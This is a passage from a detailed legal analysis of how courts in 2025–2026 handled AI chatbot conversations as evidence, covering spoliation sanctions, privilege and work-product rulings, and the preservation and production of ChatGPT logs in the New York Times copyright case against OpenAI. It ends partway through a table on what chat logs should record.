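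3. Further discovery must be unable to restore or replace it. The Slack message preserves part of ChatGPT's answer but not Kim's prompts. A copy held by OpenAI could solve the problem if the other side could get it.

To impose the most severe sanctions, such as presuming that the chat was unfavorable to Krafton, the judge would also have to find that Kim meant to deprive Fortis of the evidence.

That finding needs its own proof. In *Hernandez v. DiBiaso*, decided in March 2026, a plaintiff had sold her cell phone after the lawsuit began. The federal court in Illinois reasoned that if breaking the duty to preserve were enough to prove intent, every violation would be intentional, according to EDRM's *Plaintiff Sold Her Cell Phone After Litigation Commenced* (2026). Someone might delete a chat out of embarrassment or habit. The date of the deletion is often the best evidence of the reason,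 but unfortunately the Krafton opinion does not give the date.

Under Delaware's version of Rule 37(e), judges may presume that lost information was unfavorable to the party that lost it if the loss was reckless, even if it was not intentional, as Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Imposes Penalties for Intentional Spoliation Coupled with Forgeries and Lies* (2026) explains. Fortis would therefore have had less to prove than a plaintiff in federal court, where the presumption requires intent.

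### A lawyer punished for deleting his account

No court seems to have sanctioned a party in 2026 for deleting its own AI chats, but a federal judge in Alabama punished a lawyer in *Miller v. Regions Bank*. H. Gregory Harp, who represented the plaintiff, filed a brief containing fabricated quotations. After receiving an order to preserve evidence, he deleted his ChatGPT account and asked for an immediate refund to make sure the logs were destroyed, according to Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*.

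On May 21, Judge Harold Mooty publicly reprimanded Harp, removed him from the case, referred him to the licensing authorities and suspended him from practice for six months. eDiscovery Today's *Career-Altering Sanctions Imposed on Counsel for Deleting ChatGPT Account* (2026) reports that the judge called these "career-altering sanctions". Mooty also inferred that the missing logs would have shown that ChatGPT wrote the false quotations.

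The ruling is only a rough guide to what would happen to an employee who deleted chats about a business dispute. Mooty relied on the court's inherent authority and general principles of spoliation, and the chats mattered because they were relevant to Harp's conduct as a lawyer, not to the claims against the bank. Harp's intent was unusually easy to infer because he deleted the account after a judge told him to preserve evidence. The opinion in Kim's case doesn't even establish whether he deleted his chats before or after Fortis sued.

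## When AI chats are privileged: Heppner, Warner and later rulings

Krafton's chief executive used ChatGPT to plan a business dispute, but other people have used chatbots to prepare for court and claimed that their chats are protected. Judges began ruling on these claims in February 2026. They have rarely applied attorney-client privilege to chatbot conversations but have often accepted claims of work-product protection, at least in civil cases.

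### Bradley Heppner's 31 documents

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Bradley Heppner, a corporate executive, with defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. When FBI agents searched his home in November 2025, they seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Heppner had created them after he received a grand jury subpoena and learned he was the target of the investigation. They outlined his possible defenses, and he later shared them with his lawyers, who had not asked him to use Claude.

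Judge Jed Rakoff ruled on February 10, 2026 that prosecutors could read the documents, and gave his reasons a week later. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, found that they lacked "at least two, if not all three" elements of attorney-client privilege:

1. Heppner was not communicating with a lawyer. Claude isn't one, and Rakoff considered that enough to defeat the claim.
2. The exchanges were not confidential. Under its privacy policy, Anthropic could collect prompts and outputs, train Claude on them, and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena.
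3. Heppner was not trying to get legal advice from Claude. Rakoff thought this was perhaps a closer call, because the lawyers maintained that Heppner had used Claude in order to talk to them.

The third ground is the weakest. Rakoff noted that Claude disclaims giving legal advice, and quoted the answer it gave prosecutors. But that answer is poor evidence of what Heppner wanted, since people ask chatbots legal questions despite the disclaimers.

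Heppner later shared the documents with his lawyers, but Rakoff wrote that unprivileged communications are not "alchemically changed" into privileged ones when a client passes them to counsel. In a footnote, he also concluded that Heppner had waived any privilege in the information he had received from his lawyers and typed into the chatbot, because he had shared it with Claude and Anthropic. On this reasoning, a client who pastes a lawyer's memo into a consumer chatbot to have it explained could lose protection for what the lawyer wrote.

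The footnote rested on few facts. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) lists several that Rakoff did not address, including whether Heppner had opted out of training and whether anyone at Anthropic would have read his chats.

Rakoff left open the possibility of privilege if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. In that case, he wrote, Claude "might arguably be said" to have functioned like a professional working as the lawyers' agent. He cited *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which extended privilege to an accountant who helps a lawyer advise a client. Rakoff's remark was an aside and isn't binding, but lawyers have based advice on it. Debevoise's *SDNY Rules AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected by Privilege* (2026) recommends that clients state in their prompts that they are acting at counsel's direction. A client could type that without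 any such direction, so a dated email from the lawyer would be better evidence.

### Heppner's work product claim

Rakoff also rejected the work-product claim. He read the case law of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court above him, as protecting lawyers' thinking. The doctrine therefore covered materials prepared "by or at the behest of counsel", but Heppner had acted on his own. His lawyers conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy when he created them, though they affected it later.

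This part of the ruling has attracted more doubt. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls it surprising. In civil suits, Federal Rule 26(b)(3) protects materials prepared for litigation "by or for another party or its representative", so a party doesn't need a lawyer's involvement. That rule does not govern criminal cases. The criminal rules do protect documents that a defendant makes while preparing a defense, but only from pretrial discovery. Those rules might have protected Heppner's 31 documents if prosecutors had requested them in discovery, but agents had taken them with a search warrant.

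### Sohyon Warner's drafts

On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti decided a dispute in Detroit over a plaintiff's use of ChatGPT. Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself, was suing her former employer, Gilbarco, for discrimination. She had admitted using ChatGPT to answer legal questions and draft filings, and Gilbarco demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the case.

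Patti refused to order this in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, he found that the request was irrelevant or disproportionate and that Rule 26(b)(3) protected the material anyway because it would show Warner's thinking about her case. He agreed with her that a contrary ruling "would nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment".

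Gilbarco had also argued that Warner gave up any protection by typing her thoughts into ChatGPT. Patti answered that generative AI programs are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background. That answer is incomplete because ChatGPT, unlike a word processor on a laptop, sends the text to a company that can store and reuse it. Patti's conclusion is easier to defend under the ordinary rules of waiver.

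### Why the two protections are lost differently

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer. A client who reveals them to any outsider usually loses the privilege, unless the outsider is helping the lawyer, as an interpreter would. The work-product doctrine protects one side's case preparation from the other side. A party usually loses that protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way that makes an adversary substantially more likely to get it.

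Suppose a plaintiff shows her sister her lawyer's email assessing the case, along with her own notes for cross-examining a witness. She has probably waived privilege in the email, but her notes are still protected as work product because her sister is not going to give them to the defendant. A chatbot vendor is more like the sister than the defendant. Rakoff's view that Heppner's chats were not confidential is therefore consistent with Patti's conclusion that Warner's remained protected.

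Heppner's position was a little different even on the work product test, because his adversary was the government and Anthropic's policy allowed the company to share chats with the government. Prosecutors could have argued that using Claude made disclosure to them more likely. Rakoff did not need to rely on this argument because he found that the documents had never been work product.

### Archie Morgan and his AI tool

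A third ruling came from Colorado, where Archie Morgan, also without a lawyer, was suing V2X for employment discrimination. V2X wanted to know which AI tool he was using on its confidential documents. It also wanted a stricter protective order, the court order that limits what each side may do with the other's confidential material. Morgan replied that his choice of software was work product.

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) held on March 30 that Rule 26(b)(3) can protect a self-represented litigant's use of AI. She relied on the rule's wording and history. Before 1970, some courts protected only what lawyers prepared, but that year's amendments extended protection to material prepared by or for a party. Courts have since applied this protection to litigants' diaries and notebooks.

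She distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case, to which Rule 26(b)(3) did not apply, and because Heppner had acted apart from his lawyer, while someone in Morgan's position is both party and advocate. The rule's text supports the first distinction, but Rakoff's reasoning extends to civil cases. He expressly disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card*, a civil case in which a magistrate judge in his own district had protected a plaintiff's communications without requiring a lawyer's direction. A civil litigant in Manhattan who has a lawyer and uses a chatbot on her own therefore can't be sure which view a judge will take.

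Morgan still had to name his AI tool because he had not shown how the name would reveal his strategy, and V2X had good reason to ask where its documents had gone. Dominguez Braswell also barred both sides from putting confidential material into an AI system unless the vendor's contract met certain conditions. The contract had to prohibit the vendor from training on the material and from disclosing it beyond what the service requires (Desai and Haars, 2026, *AI, privilege, and discovery in view of ‘Heppner’ and ‘Morgan’*). The judge recognized that this restriction would put people without lawyers at a disadvantage, since they may have access only to consumer tools. Morgan could keep his chats private but could no longer use standard ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to analyze V2X's confidential documents.

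A federal court in New Mexico adopted her reasoning in April, according to Damien Charlotin's database of such rulings. The database also lists a Michigan plaintiff, Littiece Jones, who had ChatGPT open during her deposition in her lawsuit against Delta Air Lines and would not say whether she was typing into it. She wrongly claimed attorney-client privilege, although she had no attorney. The court ordered her to answer without AI.

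### A businessman's chats and a subpoena to OpenAI

*Warner* and *Morgan* involved people acting as their own lawyers. In June the Texas Business Court extended protection to a client whose company had lawyers. Kris Tate, a principal of Tate Group Automotive, had discussed litigation over a car dealership buyout with ChatGPT. *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (Kelly, Pencook and colleagues, 2026) reports that Judge Grant Dorfman read the conversations privately and found that most were work product. The Texas rule covers material prepared and mental impressions developed "by or for a party", and Dorfman saw no requirement that a lawyer be involved. He rejected *Heppner* and adopted the waiver test from *Warner* and *Morgan*.

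He also ordered the company to hand over a few pages that were not work product and to identify every discovery document it had shared with ChatGPT. Kelly and colleagues point out that the list could give the defendants grounds to accuse the company of breaking the protective order. The ruling is a minute entry (a short note on the court's docket) and is not final by its own terms.

The day after Dorfman's ruling, a judge on Long Island decided whether a litigant could get an opponent's chats from the chatbot's vendor. Alpha Tech Lending's founder and others were suing its former president, John Recchio, who represented himself. They subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and outputs he had used to write court filings and messages to the plaintiffs, and for any chats that mentioned them, the company or the claims.

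In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), Justice Rhonda Fischer found *Morgan* persuasive and quashed the subpoena, holding that OpenAI did not have to produce anything unless a court ordered otherwise. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) reports that Recchio had compared his chats to notes on a legal pad. Kentucky's attorney general made a similar comparison about Louisville's chats.

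The result seems right for Recchio's drafts of court papers but less convincing for the rest. Under the New York test that Fischer cited, the protection covers only material prepared "solely in anticipation of litigation". A chat that mentioned Alpha Tech could have been about an ordinary business decision, but Fischer quashed the whole subpoena without separating such chats from his legal preparation. That gives the plaintiffs a reasonable argument on appeal. Their lawyer announced an appeal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

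A federal court in Florida considered this point more carefully on October 21. In a suit by the Fontainebleau hotel, a defendant wanted to withhold all its communications with AI platforms. The law firm Crowell (2026), which tracks these rulings, reports that the court refused to protect them as a class. Work product protection could cover AI chats, even those no lawyer had requested, but the defendant had to claim it for each document and provide evidence that the document was prepared for litigation. This takes more work than a blanket rule, but it prevents a party from hiding ordinary business chats among its legal ones.

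### Lawyers' prompts and experts' prompts

Lawyers have the strongest claim to work product, because the questions they ask can reveal their theory of a case. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit over song lyrics, a federal magistrate judge in California protected prompts that the music publishers had used to investigate Claude but had not relied on in court. Dominguez Braswell cites an older appeals court decision on the same principle, which protected a lawyer's selection of documents from the thousands produced in a lawsuit.

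A testifying expert who selects documents gets much less protection. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven. Its expert, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, testified that she used "AI as a sieve" to find potentially relevant documents. A research assistant ran the search with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a dedicated Microsoft Azure environment.

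In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the group to disclose her team's prompts because he considered them part of her method, which an opponent may examine. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) describes the order as apparently the first federal decision of its kind. It was on hold until November, when District Judge Vernon Oliver affirmed it and added a second reason. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), he held that prompts used to choose what an expert reads are part of "the basis" for her opinions. The federal rules require an expert's report to disclose that basis even if the other side never asks.

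The group has until December 18 to comply, which may be difficult because the team kept no complete record of its prompts. According to Charlotin's database, Farrish's order requires a party that finds no prompts after a diligent search to certify that none exist, and the party risks sanctions if the certification is false.

The stricter treatment is justified. Warner's chats helped her decide what to argue, and the court could judge her arguments without reading the chats. But Oreskes' conclusions depend partly on which documents the model left out, and Shell can't check those omissions without knowing what the team asked the model for.

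| Case | Who used the AI | Account | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | Criminal defendant, without his lawyers' direction | Consumer Claude | Outlining defenses | No protection |
| *Warner* | Plaintiff without a lawyer | ChatGPT, type unclear | Legal questions and draft filings | Work product |
| *Morgan* | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Tool not named in the order | Preparing the case | Work product, but the plaintiff must name the tool |
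| *Tate Group* | Principal of a company with lawyers | ChatGPT, apparently personal | Preparing the case | Mostly work product, but the company must list the discovery documents it shared |
| *Assini* | Defendant without a lawyer | OpenAI accounts in his name | Filings and other case preparation | Subpoena to OpenAI quashed |
| *Fontainebleau* | Civil defendant | AI platforms, type unclear | Disputed | No blanket protection |
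| *Conservation Law Foundation* | Expert's team | GPT-4o on Microsoft Azure | Choosing documents for the expert | Disclosure ordered |

The purpose of the chats and the user's role explain these results better than the type of account does. Martínez (2026), in *Texas Judge Shields Some ChatGPT Chats As Work Product*, describes the Texas chats as personal, yet most stayed private. The expert's team worked in a dedicated business environment but has to disclose its prompts. Trial judges made all of these rulings, and as of early December 2026 no appeals court seems to have reviewed any of them.

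### Vendors' terms and cloud email

The vendor's terms matter more for attorney-client privilege, which depends on confidentiality. One objection to Rakoff's reliance on Anthropic's privacy policy is that lawyers and clients routinely send each other privileged messages through commercial email services. Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged* observes that many of those services have disclaimers similar to Claude's. Dominguez Braswell asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had "forfeited all rights to confidentiality and privacy". She cited decisions holding that people can keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in information that a phone or email company stores. Those cases concern government searches, not privilege, but she found the principle useful.

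She also argued that the case for privacy may be stronger for chatbots than for email, because chatbots simulate empathy and encourage people to confide. That explains why users feel they are speaking in private better than it justifies the feeling. She acknowledged that many vendors train their models on what users type, a risk that traditional email and storage services do not usually pose.

The email comparison seriously weakens Rakoff's second ground, that the chats weren't confidential. If a company's right to read and disclose messages destroyed confidentiality, much ordinary legal correspondence would lose its privilege too. But the comparison doesn't answer his first ground, that Claude isn't a lawyer. A client can use Gmail to write to a lawyer, but a prompt to Claude doesn't reach one. It is more like an email to a friend about one's legal troubles, which isn't privileged even if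 the server is secure.

Some critics reply that a chatbot isn't a friend either. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded a company that builds AI for courts, criticized the ruling in "The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor". The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling. Rakoff had considered a version of the critics' argument, that typing into Claude is like using a cloud-based word processor. He answered that using a word processor isn't privileged in itself, and that every recognized privilege requires "a trusting human relationship".

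His answer is correct but incomplete. Treating the chatbot as a tool does not create a privilege, but it could preserve an existing one. Courts sometimes protect notes a client writes in order to talk to a lawyer, even before the lawyer sees them. Rakoff refused to treat Heppner's documents this way because he had "first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third-party, Claude". If Claude is a tool and the vendor must keep the text confidential, that reason mostly no longer applies.

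### Would an enterprise account have helped?

Rakoff's point about confidentiality would have been much weaker if Heppner had used an enterprise account under a contract that barred the vendor from training on his chats or disclosing them except under legal process. Heppner could then have argued that the documents were notes for his lawyers, kept on a secure system. He might still have lost, because Rakoff considered the absence of a lawyer enough to defeat privilege. A lawyer's instruction to use the chatbot would have helped him more than a better contract.

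Debevoise likewise expects enterprise accounts to strengthen privilege claims but not to guarantee them. Kelly and colleagues add that the protection depends on what the contract lets the vendor do with the text, not on the "enterprise" label. They advise checking the contract's terms on training, retention periods, deletion rights and subcontractor access.

Judges have made a similar distinction in protective orders. A federal court in Kansas barred the parties in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* from uploading any discovery material to open AI tools but allowed closed ones, partly because no one could reliably retrieve documents from a tool that trains on them. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* cites this order and *Morgan* as signs that lawyers should expect judges to scrutinize how they use AI in discovery.

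An enterprise account can also hurt its user. If an employee uses her company's Copilot to plan a discrimination suit against it, the company can usually read her strategy. A court might well find that she had waived work product protection, however good the vendor's terms were, so a consumer account would have been safer for her.

### Government lawyers and their clients

A government lawyer who uses a chatbot to prepare a case should have the same work product protection as a private lawyer. Exemption 5 normally extends that protection to US FOIA requests. As Spencer Fane explains, an opponent in court can sometimes overcome the protection by showing a substantial need for the material. Showing such a need doesn't help a FOIA requester, because the exemption depends on what litigants *ordinarily* get.

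Most officials who ask chatbots legal questions are not lawyers. A non-lawyer who asks ChatGPT whether a rezoning needed a public hearing is in much the same position as Heppner, and forwarding the answer to the city attorney won't make it privileged. Kingsland's city manager asked ChatGPT to reword his email to an environmental group about the missing hearing. Because he wasn't writing to a lawyer, the city would have had trouble claiming attorney-client privilege for the prompt. To claim work-product protection, the city would have had to show that he wrote the prompt because he expected a lawsuit.

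The claim is much stronger if an agency's lawyer asks an official to use an approved enterprise chatbot to assemble a timeline for a pending suit. The agency is a party, the official is preparing material on its behalf, and Rakoff left open the possibility of protection when a lawyer requests the work. But neither protection covers a policy decision just because someone may later challenge it in court. Justin Fox's prompts about humanities grants, for instance, were for deciding which grants to cancel, so the likelihood of a lawsuit would not have made them work product.

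Government lawyers also seek other people's chats. After *Warner* and *Morgan*, they will probably fail if they demand everything a self-represented opponent typed into a chatbot, but they have a better chance of learning which tool the opponent used and which of the agency's confidential documents the opponent entered into it.

In Britain, the Upper Tribunal took a stricter view of consumer chatbots in *Munir*, an immigration case, in November 2025. It warned that uploading client letters or Home Office decisions to an "open source" tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege. It considered closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot safe for summarizing documents. The description of ChatGPT is inaccurate, because typing something into it does not publish it. Copilot also has a consumer version. A British government lawyer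 would still be wise to follow the warning and use only tools whose contracts keep the text confidential.

Privilege doesn't entitle an agency to delete a chat. A litigation hold covers relevant privileged material, and records law still determines how long the agency must keep the chat. Deleting it could also defeat the agency's privilege claim if a judge demands evidence for each document, as the Florida court did. Kelly and colleagues advise recording who directed the use of AI, why, and under what terms. Without such a record, an agency might be unable to prove that its lawyer requested a chat.

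## OpenAI is ordered to preserve and produce users' conversations

Users' conversations with ChatGPT are evidence in a copyright case against OpenAI in Manhattan. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on Times articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduced them for users. The court later combined the suit with others by newspapers and authors. In May 2024 the news organizations asked for chat logs related to their articles, including prompts and outputs.

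### The order to stop deleting

In January 2025 the news organizations complained that OpenAI was still purging deleted and temporary chats within about 30 days. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymize the chats of people who had requested deletion, and what law would prevent that. The company cited users' wishes and privacy laws, and said it could not save only the chats that mentioned the plaintiffs' articles.

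Four months later, OpenAI still had not told Wang whether it would set the deleted chats aside. In her *Order* of May 13, Wang (2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

The next day OpenAI (2025) asked her to reconsider, arguing that the order made it disregard commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses, schools and governments. It also argued that it already kept tens of billions of chats, so the few it deleted would add nothing.

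That second argument works only if deleted chats resemble the ones OpenAI keeps. In a second *Order* three days after the first, Wang (2025) repeated her January hypothetical of a user who gets around the Times's paywall through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. If users did this, a sample of the surviving chats would understate the copying. This is a good reason to expect some difference between the two groups, but it doesn't show how large the difference is. Wang invited the parties to propose a way of measuring it.

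At a hearing on May 27, she stressed that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the litigation, rejected OpenAI's challenge to the order on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright.

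In an October order, Wang ended OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI resumed its usual deletions, but it had to keep the chats it had already saved and continue saving chats from accounts the news organizations had flagged.

### Which accounts the orders covered

The May order made no exceptions for types of account, but in practice it left some out, as OpenAI explained to customers that June. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* pointed out that the order reached paying customers of the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. The later order to produce 20 million chats covered fewer kinds of account, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

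| Account | Did OpenAI have to save deleted chats? | Could the 20 million include its chats? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, and temporary chats too | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team (later renamed Business) | Yes | No |
| API | Yes, unless the contract barred OpenAI from storing the text | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | No |

OpenAI told the court that it did not have "possession, custody, or control" of enterprise logs. A litigant who wants those chats therefore has to request them from the employer. The Team plan was also for workplaces, but its customers' deletions did not take effect while the order was in force.

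The 20 million chats date from December 2022 to November 2024. Kingsland's city manager had used a free account since November 2023, so the chats eligible for selection presumably included about a year of city business.

### Twenty million conversations

The news organizations first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion chats, then asked the court for 120 million. They eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a start, and in August 2025 they gave OpenAI a list of the chats they wanted. OpenAI began retrieving them and removing names, contact details and identifying numbers.

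In October the two sides discovered that they disagreed about what would happen next. The news organizations expected to receive the whole sample, while OpenAI planned to search it and hand over only the relevant chats. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million in an order dated November 7, and refused to reconsider on December 3. She called users' privacy interests sincere but considered three safeguards sufficient, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider:

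1. The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of chats OpenAI had stored.
2. OpenAI would de-identify the chats.
3. A protective order was already in place.

Sources disagree about what share of OpenAI's chats this was. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) puts it at 0.5%, but the court put it at less than 0.05%. The higher figure is probably a misplaced decimal point, because it implies that OpenAI had only 4 billion chats. The court's figure implies more than 40 billion, which fits the "tens of billions" in the orders.

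De-identification is the weakest of the three safeguards. In its December 10 objection, OpenAI (2025) said its process was not designed to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone, such as medical details or confidential source code. Bellingham could black out its encampment-tracking code before releasing employees' chats, but if the same chat had been in OpenAI's sample, the code might well have gone to the plaintiffs' lawyers.

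People can also sometimes work out who wrote a de-identified text. OpenAI reminded the court that in 2006 AOL published the anonymized searches of 650,000 users, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her queries.

The protective order does more to address this concern, because it allows only the parties and their experts to see the material. OpenAI says it also restricted copying and printing. These measures limit how far a private chat can spread, but opposing lawyers can still read it.

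### OpenAI's narrower proposal

OpenAI proposed instead to find chats related to the plaintiffs' works, using search terms and strings of words that matched their articles, and produce those. For all other chats, it would provide only software-generated labels showing what people used ChatGPT for, without revealing what they had typed.

The news organizations and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats were related to the organizations' works, which would be between 200 and 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million.

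Wang ordered the rest because OpenAI's defense was fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts deciding whether a use is fair consider its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. OpenAI wanted to show that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to news articles, so ordinary chats were relevant too.

The labels might have shown this without exposing anyone's text, but the plaintiffs would have had to trust OpenAI's searches and classifications. Data Privacy and Security Insider similarly points out that a party offering to run the search keeps control of the tools, so its opponent may be unable to check whether it missed anything. This concern seems to deserve more weight than OpenAI gave it, since a search for matching words can miss a close paraphrase.

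OpenAI also relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which a federal appeals court overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations without first limiting them to relevant ones. Stein rejected the comparison on January 5, 2026, and upheld Wang's orders. The people in *Rajaratnam* had not known they were being recorded, and the wiretaps might have been illegal, whereas ChatGPT's users had chosen to send their words to OpenAI, and nobody questioned its right to keep them. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

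He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. The federal rules do require judges to limit discovery when a party can get the same material in a less burdensome way. But labels and search results differ from the chats themselves, so the rule gave OpenAI less support than the company claimed.

### Staff chats at The New York Times

OpenAI also asked the Times for the logs of ChatExplorer, a tool that Times staff used with OpenAI's models, to rebut the newspaper's claim that those models harm journalism. The Times objected that the logs contained confidential reporting. In September 2025 Wang refused to make the newspaper produce them, and OpenAI's objection to that ruling was still pending in December.

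The logs reportedly contained about 80,000 entries and would have taken more than 1,300 hours to review, at just under a minute each. One person working full time would need about eight months.

The 20 million chats were 250 times as many as in the other order, but OpenAI did not have to pay people to read them. Vincent Monaco, the employee who testified for OpenAI about its data, estimated that de-identifying them all would take one engineer three to four weeks at a fifth of full time. That is roughly 24 to 32 hours of work, not counting retrieval and computing costs. Reading the chats at the Times's pace would have taken about 330,000 hours.

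Proportionality also depends on how much the evidence would help. Users' chats could contain both the alleged copying and the everyday uses that support OpenAI's defense. The Times's logs would mainly have shown that its staff found AI useful, and 1,300 hours is a lot of work for that evidence.

OpenAI still had a fair complaint. The Times could ask its lawyers to look for confidential reporting in its own logs, but no lawyer was going to check 20 million chats on behalf of the people who wrote them. Production was cheap partly because no one did this review for users.

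An agency or company could use the same arithmetic to oppose a demand for every employee's chats. But if a search reduced 80,000 entries to 800, reviewing them would take only about 13 hours.

### The sanctions motion

OpenAI had to start producing the sample before Stein ruled, because Wang refused to suspend her order. The version it delivered on December 15, 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly 1,000 per chat. Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on January 22, a week before the period for gathering evidence ended.

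In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats, from before it introduced a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions.

On July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed a broader motion accusing OpenAI of deleting evidence and concealing what it could search. They asked Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats, to find that complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying of their work, to tell the jury so, and to award them their costs.

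Some of the allegations are stronger than others. The motion alleges that OpenAI "deleted or compressed" billions of chats, but compressed chats still exist. OpenAI decompressed 20 million of them for the sample, so Rule 37(e), which covers lost information, applies poorly to them. The claim about chats deleted early in 2025 is weaker because Wang had refused that January to order OpenAI to keep everything, though OpenAI still had the ordinary duty to preserve relevant evidence.

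The accusation that OpenAI kept deleting chats after May 13, 2025 is more serious because the order was explicit. According to the motion, OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the chats on the plaintiffs' list because it had deleted them. It replaced another 731,402 after a processing error. The plaintiffs put the total at 10% of the sample, although the two figures add up to about 9%. OpenAI may have deleted some of the chats after September 26, when the order no longer covered most new deletions.

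The plaintiffs say the changes left the sample with too few chats in which ChatGPT had retrieved news articles from the web to answer a question. Random replacements would do little harm to a sample of this size, but if the plaintiffs are right, the missing chats differed from the rest in a way that matters to the case, much as Wang had feared.

The plaintiffs' allegation of concealment concerns OpenAI's statements that it could not readily search its logs. In May 2025 Monaco swore that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of chats for specific content and would need to design one. The plaintiffs say that his testimony in April 2026 contradicted this, and that OpenAI had assembled a de-identified set of 78 million chats by June 2023. OpenAI told them in May 2026 that this set had been available to inspect since April 2025. They replied that it had been hidden among the training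 data. Much of Monaco's later testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion, so outsiders can't judge how directly it contradicts his earlier statement.

OpenAI responded to the sanctions motion in mid-August. It accused the plaintiffs of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent millions of dollars on the production, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Mealey’s *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued that the plaintiffs had mischaracterized routine discovery practices.

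Wang does not seem to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists events up to October 30 without mentioning a decision, though the list is selective. On the same page, OpenAI accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models.

### An official's deleted chat

Suppose a city planner discussed a permit with ChatGPT on a free account in July 2025 and deleted the chat the same day. The planner could no longer see it, and OpenAI would have erased it by late August under its normal policy. But Wang's order required OpenAI to keep a copy, which the policy allowed under its exception for legal reasons.

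The surviving copy probably wouldn't help a journalist, because the city can't retrieve it and OpenAI stored it separately for the copyright case. Even with access to the 20 million chats, a journalist couldn't search them for the planner's name, because OpenAI set out to remove names.

If a developer sued over the permit, the copy would matter more, because the city could point to the copy to try to avoid sanctions for the deletion. The developer would then have to get the copy, perhaps with the planner's consent or a court order, and could use the chat against a planner who had assumed it no longer existed.

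The planner would have had little say in whether conversations were preserved or produced. OpenAI's users were not parties to the copyright case, so OpenAI argued for their privacy, which also gave it a reason to hand over less evidence. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called its concern "a pretext". The privacy argument helped to bring about de-identification and limits on access, but it did not stop the production.

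Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted by ABA Journal, concluded that chats may end up in court "regardless of your privacy settings". That is true of the settings on a consumer account, because the preservation order covered deleted and temporary chats. An employer's contract with OpenAI mattered more than these settings. OpenAI did not have to save deleted chats from Enterprise accounts, and it had no chats to save from API customers whose contracts barred storage.

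## What a log must contain, who should keep it and for how long

OpenAI's users had little say in which of their chats OpenAI kept for the copyright case. A government or company that supplies enterprise accounts can usually decide which chats to keep before anyone files a records request or a lawsuit. It has to choose what to store with each session, who holds the copy and when to delete it.

### Six questions

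An auditor, judge or reporter who wants to check how an official used a chatbot usually has six questions.

| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Who used the chatbot? | The user's name and job, the account, and the time of each message |
| For what decision? | A case number or a link to the final document |
| What did the user give it? | Every prompt and attached file, plus the system instructions |
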